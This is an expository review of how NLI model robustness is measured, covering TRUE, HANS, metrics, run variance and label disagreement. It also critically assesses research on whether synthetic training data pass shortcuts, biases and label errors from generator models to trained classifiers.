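Other NLI datasets are the easiest to use for testing accuracy outside the training domain because most have the same three labels. Accuracy varies widely between them. The largest T5 that Hosseini and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 92% on MNLI, 66% on WANLI and 55% on Adversarial NLI.

Researchers also convert data from other tasks. QNLI comes from a question-answering dataset and pairs each question with a sentence from Wikipedia. The label is entailment if the sentence contains the answer. FEVER-NLI comes from fact-checking, where Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. For *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI Through Strategic Data Selection*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) made COPA-NLI from a test about causes and effects.

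Converting a dataset to the NLI format can change the task. A question can't be true or false, so a model might do badly on QNLI simply because it has never had to judge one. Converted data can also contain some of the same shortcuts as MNLI. People wrote FEVER's claims for the dataset, as crowd workers wrote MNLI's hypotheses, so they may have used negation in the same way.

### The 11 datasets in TRUE

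The TRUE benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a text is factually consistent with its source. A text is consistent if it agrees with the source on every fact, whether or not the source is right. The benchmark converts the human judgments in 11 existing datasets to yes-or-no labels.

| Dataset | Type of text | Examples | Consistent | What counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Summaries | 671 | 33.2% | Most annotators approved each sentence |
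| SummEval | Summaries | 1,600 | 81.6% | All three experts gave 5 out of 5 |
| MNBM | Summaries | 2,500 | 10.2% | Most annotators found nothing made up |
| QAGS-CNNDM | Summaries | 235 | 48.1% | Most annotators approved each sentence |
| QAGS-XSum | Summaries | 239 | 48.5% | Most annotators approved each sentence |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 836 | 33.7% | The source entails the response |
| Q² | Dialogue | 1,088 | 57.7% | One of the dataset's creators approved it |
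| DialFact | Dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% | Wikipedia supports the response |
| FEVER | Fact-checking | 18,209 | 35.1% | Wikipedia supports the claim |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 63,054 | 49.9% | Wikipedia supports the claim |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 8,000 | 44.2% | The two sentences are paraphrases |

Some of these conversions are approximate. Half of a sentence is consistent with the whole without being a paraphrase of it, but PAWS still works because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the original. In the dialogue sets, a response may include a personal remark such as "I've never heard of stamps". TRUE's definition excludes such remarks, but an NLI model classifies them as unsupported by the source.

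Some labels are also wrong. The benchmark's creators found errors in 10 of 100 random examples, and in 35 of 80 examples that the three best systems had all misclassified.

### From three labels to two

To use an NLI model on TRUE, researchers merge neutral and contradiction into non-entailment, as with HANS. The result can depend on whether they pick the most likely label before or after merging. Suppose a model assigns a pair probabilities of 40% for entailment, 35% for neutral and 25% for contradiction. Picking the label first gives entailment, but adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first gives non-entailment, at 60%. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by training separate two-label models for TRUE.

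Merging labels also changes what a score means. Random guessing gets 33% with three labels and 50% with two. If the three original labels were equally common, always answering "non-entailment" would get 67%. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) use two labels throughout *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* and report 53% on Adversarial NLI for OPT, a 30-billion-parameter language model. That score would be respectable with three labels, but with two it is close to random guessing.

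A two-label score also doesn't show when a model confuses neutral and contradiction. This matters for a tool like HallDetect, which treats claims the source contradicts differently from claims it doesn't mention.

### Accuracy and ROC AUC

With two labels, accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which a text counts as consistent. ROC AUC, the measure most studies report for TRUE, doesn't need one. The ROC curve plots the share of consistent texts the model accepts against the share of inconsistent texts it accepts, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve, which equals the probability that the model gives a random consistent text a higher score than a random inconsistent one, as Opitz (2024) explains in *Schroedinger's Threshold*. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, though papers often multiply these values by 100.

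For example, suppose a model gives three consistent texts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two inconsistent texts scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The consistent text has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a consistent and an inconsistent text, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies four of the five texts correctly, an accuracy of 80%.

Suppose that in another domain the model's scores for five such texts are all half as high. Their order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.83. But every score is below 0.5, so the model rejects all five texts and its accuracy falls to 40%. A threshold of 0.25 would bring it back to 80%, but finding that threshold requires labelled examples from the new domain.

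Opitz compared 11 systems on nine of TRUE's datasets, setting the thresholds for each dataset using the other eight, as someone facing a new domain would have to. A T5 model trained on Adversarial NLI had the highest AUC, at 81.5. The Q² system, which generates questions about a text and checks the answers against the source, had 80.7. By accuracy, Q² came first, with 75.0% against 74.0% for T5.

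Accuracy can also mislead when most texts have the same label. In MNBM, 89.8% of texts are inconsistent, so a program that always answered "inconsistent" would be 89.8% accurate. BLEU, a simple word-overlap measure, had that same accuracy, the second best on MNBM, but the worst AUC (49.3). Opitz presents this as a case where a system performs much better by accuracy. The T5 model, which ranked MNBM's texts best, had an accuracy of only 73.6%.

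### What an average hides

Most studies average scores across test sets, giving each set the same weight regardless of size. On the TRUE benchmark, one QAGS-CNNDM example then counts as much as 268 from VitaminC. An accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.6 points on QAGS-CNNDM and 0.16 points on VitaminC. For the largest T5, Hosseini and colleagues report an average AUC of 85.75 when it is trained on GNLI and 85.69 when it is trained on a mixture of the other three training sets. A change of 0.7 points on QAGS-CNNDM alone could reverse that order. Weighting by size isn't clearly better, because VitaminC would then make up 60% of the average.

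One unusual test set can also decide the winner. Without MNBM, T5 overtakes Q² in Opitz's accuracy averages, with 74.1% against 73.6%. It also loses its first place by AUC, to a system called SummaC that applies an NLI model sentence by sentence. (This is approximate, because Opitz also used MNBM to set the thresholds for the other datasets.)

Splitting a dataset into several test sets gives it more weight in an average. Stacey and colleagues count the three rounds of Adversarial NLI separately, so Adversarial NLI makes up half of their average over six hard test sets.

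### Benchmarks with several test sets

A fixed collection of test sets makes it harder for researchers to pick only those that suit their method. Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built one called BOSS, with 20 datasets for five tasks. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each task has one large training set and three out-of-domain test sets. For NLI, models are trained on MNLI and tested on Adversarial NLI, WANLI and ContractNLI. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) reuses BOSS to test compressed models and explains that ContractNLI's premises are whole contracts, all paired with the same list of hypotheses.

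Yuan and colleagues wanted harder tests because they found those in earlier studies too easy. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, 2023) found something similar when they trained 19 models on datasets from recent papers. For 14 combinations of training and test set, at least one model scored over 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 points out-of-domain, so those combinations are no longer much use for measuring robustness.

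BOSS's three NLI test sets are hard for different reasons. Adversarial NLI contains pairs that earlier models got wrong, ContractNLI has long legal documents, and WANLI has pairs modeled on difficult ones from MNLI itself. An average over the three doesn't show which of these caused a drop in accuracy. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to state what kind of shift they are testing.

Choosing hard test sets by a model's own score can also bias comparisons with that model. Stacey and colleagues call a test set challenging if their baseline, GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on SNLI, scores below 70% on it. This guarantees low baseline scores on the challenging group, so other models can look better by comparison. The grouping also depends on which model is the baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned the same way, scored 73% on the first round of Adversarial NLI and 76% on COPA-NLI, so both would have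 been in the easier group if Gemini had been the baseline. However, most of the challenging sets were designed to be hard, which lessens the concern.

Even results from several test sets may conflict. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets throughout training. They predicted each out-of-domain score from the in-domain score at the same point in training, then checked whether the prediction errors on different test sets were correlated. They found no stable pattern, as errors on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 77% on SciTail and the largest OLMo2 model scored 61%, but on PAWS they scored 50% and 70%.

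Some of that inconsistency is probably noise, because OPT stayed near 50% on three of the test sets, and there is no reason to expect small changes around chance to correlate with anything. The study also used very small training sets, so its results are weaker evidence about models trained on all of MNLI.

Later work has also moved away from fixed test sets. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures how the prompts people send to deployed models differ instead of pairing one dataset with another.

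### Differences between training runs

The same model trained twice on the same data can get very different out-of-domain scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed, which set the classification layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66%.

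On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, mean accuracy was 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. If two methods vary this much, comparing one run of each is unreliable, because the difference has a standard error of 17 points. With five runs of each, the standard error is still 7.6 points, so even a 10-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Accuracy varies less on other parts of HANS, such as the non-entailed subsequence pairs, where the standard deviation was 2 points.

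### Tuning on the test set

Researchers can also make a result look better by using the test set to choose training settings, prompts, thresholds or when to stop training. Judging by the BERT runs, someone who trained ten identical models and reported only the best score on the lexical-overlap pairs would gain about 18 points on average without improving anything.

Stacey and colleagues rule this out by using no out-of-domain data for tuning, and Boglioni and colleagues select the point in training with the best in-domain score. Neither precaution prevents test results from influencing the design of new methods over time, because researchers have published results on HANS and Adversarial NLI for years and new methods build on those that did well. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), lists this repeated use of test sets among the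 field's recurring concerns.

### Test data seen before

A test set is not out-of-domain if the model has trained on it. *TRUE* leaves VitaminC and FEVER out of its averages because one of its systems had trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER. Such exclusions make averages hard to compare between papers. The T5 model in *TRUE* averages 81.5 over the remaining nine datasets but would average 83.1 over all eleven.

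It is harder to check whether a model saw the test data during pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting this in OPT and OLMo2, and most of the results were inconclusive, though they saw no sign that the models had memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them was harder than expected.

If every model in a comparison starts from the same pretrained network, earlier exposure to the test set may raise all the scores without changing their order. Synthetic training data add another risk, because a generator trained on the test set could produce similar pairs.

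### When people disagree about the label

Researchers who compare accuracy assume that each pair has one correct label. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested this assumption by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs on which only three of the five original workers had agreed. They called the resulting dataset ChaosNLI.

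The most popular label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. For another pair, about a person with a parachute, the new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral.

These changes affect 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. A model that always gave the most popular answer would therefore score at most about 95% on MNLI, and probably less, since the study didn't recheck the other pairs. More labels don't fully solve the problem, because when another 100 people labelled a sample of the MNLI pairs, their majority matched that of the first 100 on only 86% of them.

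Models such as BERT and RoBERTa labeled about 90% of the pairs correctly where people agreed most, and about 50% where they agreed least. A model can therefore score lower on a new test set just because people agree less about its labels. Nie and colleagues suggest comparing a model's probabilities with the full spread of human answers. On the MNLI pairs, giving each label the same probability came slightly closer to that spread than any of the nine models did.

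### What to look for in a robustness claim

A claim that one model or training set is more robust than another should come with at least the following:

- the score on every test set, with its size and the score from always giving the most common label
- an explanation of how each test set differs from the training data, and why the researchers chose it
- the rule for converting labels and, if the main score is AUC, an accuracy whose threshold doesn't depend on the test set
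- results from several training runs, including how much they vary
- a baseline that uses the same pretrained model and the same number of training examples
- a statement of which data the researchers used for tuning, and whether the model or the generator could have seen the test sets
- some measure of how far people agree on the test labels

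## Whether training on machine-written pairs strengthens a shortcut

Machine-written pairs contain cues that give away the label, but this doesn't prove that training on them makes a model worse. Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: that the data contain a shortcut, that a model trained on them uses it, and that the model uses it more than it would after training on human-written pairs.

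Counts and hypothesis-only classifiers provide evidence only about the first claim. Román Jaimes conflates the first two claims by concluding from a hypothesis-only score of 61.6% on SNLI that any accuracy between chance and that figure probably comes from spurious correlations.

To show that a model uses a shortcut, researchers have to test it on pairs that contain the cue but don't have the label associated with it. Before editing any text, Ravuru and Srivastava check whether a model predicts the associated label more often on such pairs than on pairs without the cue. The result can differ between models trained on the same data. After ordinary training on MNLI, their BERT models averaged 52% on HANS and their RoBERTa models averaged 74%.

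To show that synthetic data strengthen a shortcut, researchers also need a second model that differs only in who wrote its training pairs.

### Zhang and Pavlick's experiment

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Lingze Zhang and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University tested their prediction that further training on synthetic pairs would raise a model's accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS. They expected a generator's pairs to be less diverse than human ones and to follow the lexical overlap heuristic more closely.

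Both can happen at once because the heuristic causes few errors on MNLI. Only 241 of the 391,722 MNLI pairs in the study have a label other than entailment and a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. At that rate, a test set of 9,800 pairs would contain about six, and getting all six wrong would lower a model's accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

The classifier was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a classification layer on top. The generator was a second copy of the same model, which Zhang and Pavlick trained on MNLI for one epoch. Given a sentence that named a label, it wrote a premise and a hypothesis to fit. Zhang and Pavlick kept every pair that a program could split into premise and hypothesis, which left 1,819,813 pairs.

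They prepared six starting classifiers, trained on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 and 391,722 MNLI pairs. They then trained each one further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs of one of three kinds:

| Kind of data | How they chose the pairs |
|---|---|
| Original | At random from MNLI's training set |
| Synthetic | At random from the generator's output, with equal numbers for each label |
| Biased synthetic | From the generator's output, so that every entailment has full word overlap and no other pair does |

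This makes 54 combinations. The tests were MNLI's matched test set, the whole of HANS, and the critical part of HANS, where the words overlap fully but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis.

### What happened to accuracy

Synthetic pairs raised MNLI accuracy for classifiers that had been trained on little MNLI data. With enough synthetic pairs, the gain was about as large as with original data. Neither kind of data raised accuracy much for classifiers already trained on a lot of MNLI.

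The predicted pattern, with MNLI accuracy rising and HANS accuracy falling, appeared clearly only for the classifier that started with 20,000 pairs. HANS accuracy also fell noticeably for the classifier that started with all 391,722 pairs, but it didn't fall steadily as synthetic pairs were added. Zhang and Pavlick call that case inconclusive. They report accuracies only as graphs.

Their abstract says that synthetic data did not increase reliance on the heuristic in the way they had expected. That hypothesis was about how the extra training would change each classifier. The comparison with human data is less reassuring. In most settings, the original human-written pairs raised HANS accuracy more than synthetic pairs did, or lowered it less. This second comparison is the one needed to decide whether to pay crowd workers or run a generator.

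The comparison with the starting classifier also mixes the effect of the new pairs with that of more training. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than 10 epochs, instead of the usual 3, significantly improves its HANS scores. If Llama behaves the same way, the extra training could hide some harm from the synthetic pairs. The comparison with original data avoids this problem because both sets are the same size. It has a different flaw for the classifier that started with 391,722 pairs, because that classifier had already trained on all the original pairs it then received but none of the synthetic ones.

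As Zhang and Pavlick expected, training on the biased data drove accuracy on the critical part of HANS towards zero, and these models did worst on almost every test. So the classifier can learn the heuristic from synthetic pairs, and HANS can detect it.

### More overlap, but almost the same link to the label

Zhang and Pavlick also counted how often every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

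| Label | MNLI pairs | With full overlap | Synthetic pairs | With full overlap | Increase in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 130,541 | 2,139 (1.639%) | 631,992 | 24,360 (3.854%) | 2.35 times |
| Neutral | 130,573 | 69 (0.053%) | 562,822 | 690 (0.123%) | 2.32 times |
| Contradiction | 130,608 | 172 (0.132%) | 624,999 | 1,504 (0.241%) | 1.83 times |

Full overlap occurs in 1.46% of the synthetic pairs (26,554) and 0.61% of MNLI pairs (2,380), so it is more than twice as common in the synthetic data. But the share of these pairs labelled entailment is only slightly higher in the synthetic data, at 91.7% (24,360 of 26,554) compared with 89.9% (2,139 of 2,380) in MNLI.

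To see how both can be true, write *r* for the share of a label's pairs that have full overlap. If the three labels are equally common, then

p(entailment | overlap) = r_E / (r_E + r_N + r_C)

If a generator reuses the premise's words twice as often for every label, all three rates double and their ratios stay the same. Given the invented premise "The shop that was open on Monday is not open now", a generator that reuses the premise's words might write the entailment "The shop was open on Monday", which supports the heuristic that word overlap means entailment. But it might also write the contradiction "The shop is open now", which is a counterexample.

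With the rates from the table, the formula gives a p of 89.9% for MNLI and 91.4% for the synthetic data. The second figure is slightly below 91.7% because the generator's full output contains more entailments than neutral pairs. The small rise comes almost entirely from the contradictions, whose overlap rate grew by less than the other two. If that rate had also grown by a factor of 2.35, p would have stayed at 89.9%.

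The same rates show roughly what a classifier saw in each of the largest training sets:

| Set of 73,080 pairs | Pairs that support the heuristic | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399 | 45 |
| Synthetic | 939 | 88 |
| Biased synthetic | 24,360 | 0 |

The biased set contains every overlapping entailment that the generator wrote, about 26 times as many as the ordinary synthetic set does, and no counterexamples. Its results show that the experiment could detect an extreme bias, but not necessarily a mild one, and the ordinary synthetic set is much closer to the original.

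Frequency could matter even if p hardly changes. In Gardner and colleagues' significance test, the *z* for overlap and entailment would be about 25 in the original set and 39 in the synthetic one. A classifier trained on twice as many examples of the pattern may learn it sooner, but it would also be trained on twice as many counterexamples, which help it avoid the shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to MNLI, accuracy also rose on examples from outside HANS, dramatically for short ones and modestly for long ones. Zhang and Pavlick didn't vary the pattern's frequency separately from its link to the label, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

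The counts also cover only full overlap, which is so rare in MNLI that BERT probably learned the heuristic partly from hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words. The difference between MNLI and the synthetic data may be larger or smaller for those hypotheses. Nobody checked the labels either. If the generator was supposed to write a contradiction but copied part of the premise, the pair counts as a counterexample to the heuristic even though its label is wrong.

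### How far the null result reaches

The paper mentions no repeated training runs, although HANS scores can vary widely from one run to the next. In McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs of BERT, accuracy on the critical lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. If Llama varied as much, it would take about 32 runs with each kind of data to bring the standard error of the difference down to 3 points. The overall HANS score is steadier but less sensitive, because the critical pairs make up a sixth of HANS and a 12-point fall on them lowers the overall score by only 2 points.

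The pattern at 20,000 pairs could therefore be due to chance, and so could its absence elsewhere. The advantage of original data is harder to attribute to chance because it recurs in most settings, although settings that share a starting classifier aren't independent. The heuristic may not be the cause of this advantage, since synthetic pairs with wrong labels or clumsy sentences could also lower HANS accuracy.

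Zhang and Pavlick also don't report a separate score for HANS's entailed pairs, so a lower score on the critical pairs could just mean that a model predicts entailment more often.

The choice of generator also limits the result. The generator was trained on MNLI, where 89.9% of fully overlapping pairs are entailments, and its data closely matched that figure. The data therefore inherited MNLI's shortcut without making its link to the label much stronger. A generator that works from a prompt, without training on an NLI dataset, may behave differently. GPT-4 used its main give-away word for contradictions about ten times as often as SNLI's workers used theirs, so a null result for word overlap is little evidence about give-away words.

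Filtering generated pairs to remove wrong labels could also strengthen the shortcut. Suppose a project keeps only the pairs whose intended label matches an existing classifier's prediction, and that classifier tends to follow the overlap heuristic. The filter will keep the overlapping entailments and reject many of the counterexamples. If it removed a hypothetical 80% of the 2,194 counterexamples in Zhang and Pavlick's data, the share of overlapping pairs labelled entailment would rise from 91.7% to 98.2%.

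Zhang and Pavlick describe their work as a case study and don't know whether its findings apply to other biases. They also note that original and synthetic pairs are often mixed in a single training run, whereas their study trained on one after the other. Still, they conclude that unfiltered synthetic data would probably not cause significant issues. That conclusion seems too strong for a study of one heuristic and one 7-billion-parameter model, especially as original data usually led to better results on HANS.

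### A contrary result from 2026

Zhang and Pavlick's paper appeared in May 2025 at a workshop for negative results, and there seems to be no direct replication. The closest later evidence is *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026), which studies distillation. In distillation, a small model learns to match both a larger model's output probabilities and the correct labels.

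GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased MNLI pairs, varying features such as sentence length, vocabulary and grammar. Paraphrases that would change the label were discarded, leaving up to six versions of each pair, including the original. The table shows percent accuracy for ordinary distillation with and without the paraphrases, averaged over several runs.

| Trained model | Training pairs | MNLI | HANS | SNLI |
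|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, 71 million parameters | Original | 82.0 | 52.3 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa, 71 million parameters | Original and paraphrased | 85.3 | 61.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 494 million parameters | Original | 81.9 | 51.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 494 million parameters | Original and paraphrased | 82.5 | 52.8 | 77.0 |

Adding machine-written text raised DeBERTa's accuracy on both MNLI and HANS. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted that synthetic data would raise accuracy on MNLI but lower it on HANS. DeBERTa's gain on HANS was almost 9 points, far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 1 point. Qwen's gain on HANS was about the size of that standard deviation, and its accuracy on SNLI fell.

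Kannangara and Dutta's result contradicts Zhang and Pavlick's less directly than it may seem to. Many of the give-aways in generated data come from inventing a hypothesis to fit a given label, but GPT-4.1-mini only reworded pairs that people had written and labelled. Rewording a pair may also reduce the word overlap between its two sentences, although Kannangara and Dutta don't measure this.

The paraphrased training set is also several times larger, and more data can help by itself. One version of the method gives more weight to pairs on which the larger model's predictions stay stable. With this version, DeBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.0% when it was trained on 5,000 original pairs and their paraphrases to 68.2% when it was trained on 50,000 original pairs and their paraphrases. A fairer test would compare the paraphrases with the same number of additional human-written pairs.

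## Other traits that pass from generator to trained model

A generator can pass on more than word overlap and give-away words. Researchers have traced social biases, labelling errors, writing habits and a preference for cats from one language model to another. Such traits can pass through the content of the examples, their labels, their style, or statistical patterns unrelated to their meaning. None of the experiments below uses NLI, so whether a shortcut could pass the same way is partly a matter of judgement.

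### Bias in the content of the examples

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, mixed real examples with biased ones that a language model had written, then fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. The bias ratio γ is the generated share of the training set:

γ = number of generated examples / number of all examples

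The study tested ratios of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For gender bias, the examples are short biographies of people in six professions. The generated biographies come from six types of prompt. The table shows an example of each type, made by filling in the study's templates.

| What the prompt reveals | Contextual: describe one person | Contrastive: describe the better of two |
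|---|---|---|
| One characteristic (single explicit) | A female professor | A man and a woman, both nurses at one hospital |
| Several characteristics (intersectional explicit) | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | Two software engineers, one a woman of 20 with an Arabic background and the other a man of 40 with a Chinese background |
| Only a name (implicit) | A person named João | María and João, both architects |

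The fine-tuned model then had to name the profession in real biographies. For every prompt type and ratio, accuracy rose on biographies of men and fell on biographies of women. Li and colleagues' graphs show accuracies of roughly 80% to 82% for men and 85% to 87% for women, so the gap narrowed, although they describe it as widening. The harm is clearer in the salaries the model recommended for the people in the biographies, which rose for both sexes but more for men, whose salaries were already higher.

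Li and colleagues chose the six prompt types to simulate bias, so the results don't show how biased ordinary synthetic data are. They also tried a neutral prompt that named only the profession, and Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. Even so, training on these biographies led to the largest disparities when the model recommended candidates for jobs.

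Biased data sometimes helped. For cultural bias, the model generated examples by answering opinion-survey questions in the role of someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. Ratios of 10% and 20% generally improved scores on tasks only indirectly linked to the bias, such as detecting spam or hate speech. On directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny, scores generally fell as the ratio rose. Most of these changes were no more than a few points.

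The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated. It then recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and it chose women for jobs more often. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also shifted in women's favour, while four Qwen models shifted in men's favour. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training explains its shift. The bias in a training set doesn't reliably predict even the direction of a model's shift.

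They also repeated the cycle of generating and fine-tuning five times with the neutral prompt, using half real and half generated biographies in each round. The gap in recommended salaries grew by a few thousand dollars, the model chose fewer and fewer candidates with Arabic names, and accuracy eventually fell for both men and women.

This resembles model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024. When models train repeatedly on generated data, their output can drift from the original distribution until performance breaks down irreversibly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that keeping real data in the mix reduces the problem. That may not be enough for social bias, which grew in the five-round experiment even though half the data were real. A short period of training on generated text is less dangerous. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*,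 Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that research on collapse mainly covers long runs of repeated training or replacing real data. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on its own unfiltered text, and it improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, although some gains faded and a small Llama model gained much less. NLI projects usually generate data only once, so collapse is probably a smaller risk for them than the habits of the one generator they use.

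An NLI shortcut most plausibly passes to the trained model through the content of the generated text, because a give-away word is part of that content. GPT-4's hypotheses contain both gender stereotypes and thousands of contradictions about swimming, and a model trained on those pairs could learn either. Datasets such as GNLI are also 100% synthetic, twice the highest ratio that Li and colleagues tried.

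### Errors in the labels

A generator can also do harm when it only labels existing text. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, kept the real texts of four datasets and replaced only the training labels. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled the texts after seeing three solved examples. Lu and Smith then fine-tuned RoBERTa five times on each set of labels. In the table, stability is the percentage of test examples that received the same prediction in all five runs.

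| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, 3B labels | Accuracy, 7B labels | Stability, human labels | Stability, 3B labels | Stability, 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 86.6 |
| Product categories | 96.3 | 66.1 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 30.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 88.5 | 47.4 | 77.5 |

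Machine labels did almost no damage on film reviews, but the smaller model's labels lowered accuracy on product categories by 30 points. The larger model's labels led to much better accuracy on products and somewhat better accuracy on manifestos, but predictions still varied a lot between runs. (One result looks odd. With the smaller model's labels, accuracy on manifestos had a standard deviation of 0.00 across the five runs, although half the predictions changed.)

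Performance fell most on rare classes. On the tweets, the larger model's labels lowered accuracy by 7 points but macro-F1, which weights every class equally, by 19. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that the labelling model and the RoBERTa trained on its labels did badly on the same rare classes.

They also found that accuracy stopped improving sooner with machine labels as they added training data, up to 5,000 examples. To explain this, they split the expected error into two parts:

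expected error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

Here P is the true probability of each label for a text, P_S is the labelling model's probability, and P̂ is the trained model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. More data reduces the second part by bringing the trained model closer to the labelling model, but it doesn't change the first part.

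Whether a trained model learns a shortcut depends more on the kind of labelling errors in its data than on their number. Suppose a labelling model gets 10% of NLI pairs wrong at random. The correct label is still by far the most common for every kind of pair, so a trained model with enough data can learn it. Now suppose the labelling model gets almost every pair right but follows the lexical overlap heuristic. The training set then contains no counterexamples to the heuristic, so training doesn't penalize the model for using it.

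A label check would probably miss this. Counterexamples are so rare in MNLI that the labelling model could get all of them wrong and still be more than 99.9% accurate, and a random sample of 300 pairs would probably contain none.

Looking for labels the model is unsure about may not help either. When Lu and Smith replaced the 7-billion-parameter model's least certain labels with human ones, accuracy on manifestos stayed at about 71%. It rose to 81.6% when they replaced the labels that varied depending on which solved examples were in the prompt. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels, but the result suggests that the labelling model was often confident when it was wrong.

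An NLI shortcut could therefore plausibly also pass through labels when a model labels the pairs or decides which ones to keep. However, Lu and Smith studied four tasks that involve single texts rather than pairs, and they didn't test for any particular shortcut.

### Style and other side effects

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) use the term "passive inheritance" for unintended changes in a model trained on another model's text. They had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each answer 52,000 general instructions that weren't chosen to bring out any particular trait. They then fine-tuned both models and Llama 2 13B on each set of answers, which made six combinations, including two in which a model learned from its own answers.

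The largest change was in length. The average length of answers from the smaller Llama and Mixtral more than doubled when each model was trained on the other's answers, but fell slightly when each was trained on its own. Copying alone doesn't explain the increase, because the model that originally wrote longer answers should then have started writing shorter ones.

Other traits were just as hard to predict. Some models became less socially biased after training on answers from a more biased one, but the larger Llama's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9% after it was trained on answers from the smaller Llama. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six combinations, and by 40% in the worst case. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can itself make a model more harmful, so the generators may not have caused the rise in toxicity.

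Shimabucoro and colleagues also ran a test a little closer to NLI, in which models chose between labels by judging which of two answers was better. Models trained on another model's answers agreed more with that model's choices. Mixtral's agreement with human judges fell from 67% to 57% after training on the smaller Llama's answers.

An NLI classifier doesn't write text, so it can't pick up a generator's tendency to write long answers, but it can learn style as a shortcut if style differs between labels. In SNLI, for instance, long hypotheses tend to be neutral, and a generator might exaggerate that pattern. If a generator makes all its hypotheses equally long, length doesn't predict the label, but the trained model may then do worse on short hypotheses written by people.

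Training on generated text leaves a trace in a classifier even when its accuracy looks normal. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an outside auditor uses this trace to find out whether a classifier learned from synthetic data, without seeing its training set. The auditor has a language model write 200 labelled texts for the task and calculates the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct label:

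average confidence = (1/n) Σ p(correct label | text)

If the average is above a threshold, the auditor concludes that the training data included synthetic text. To set the threshold, the auditor trains 20 other classifiers, half on real data only and half on data that are at least partly synthetic.

Wu and colleagues tested this on BERT and DistilBERT classifiers for sentiment, news topics and spam, with data from four generators. The audit was right 87% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked almost as well when the synthetic share varied between 10% and 100% as when all the training data were synthetic. Querying the classifier with real texts instead was right 93% of the time for wholly synthetic training data but only 68% for mixtures. An auditor with full access to the classifier can optimise the inputs directly, which raised the average to 94%.

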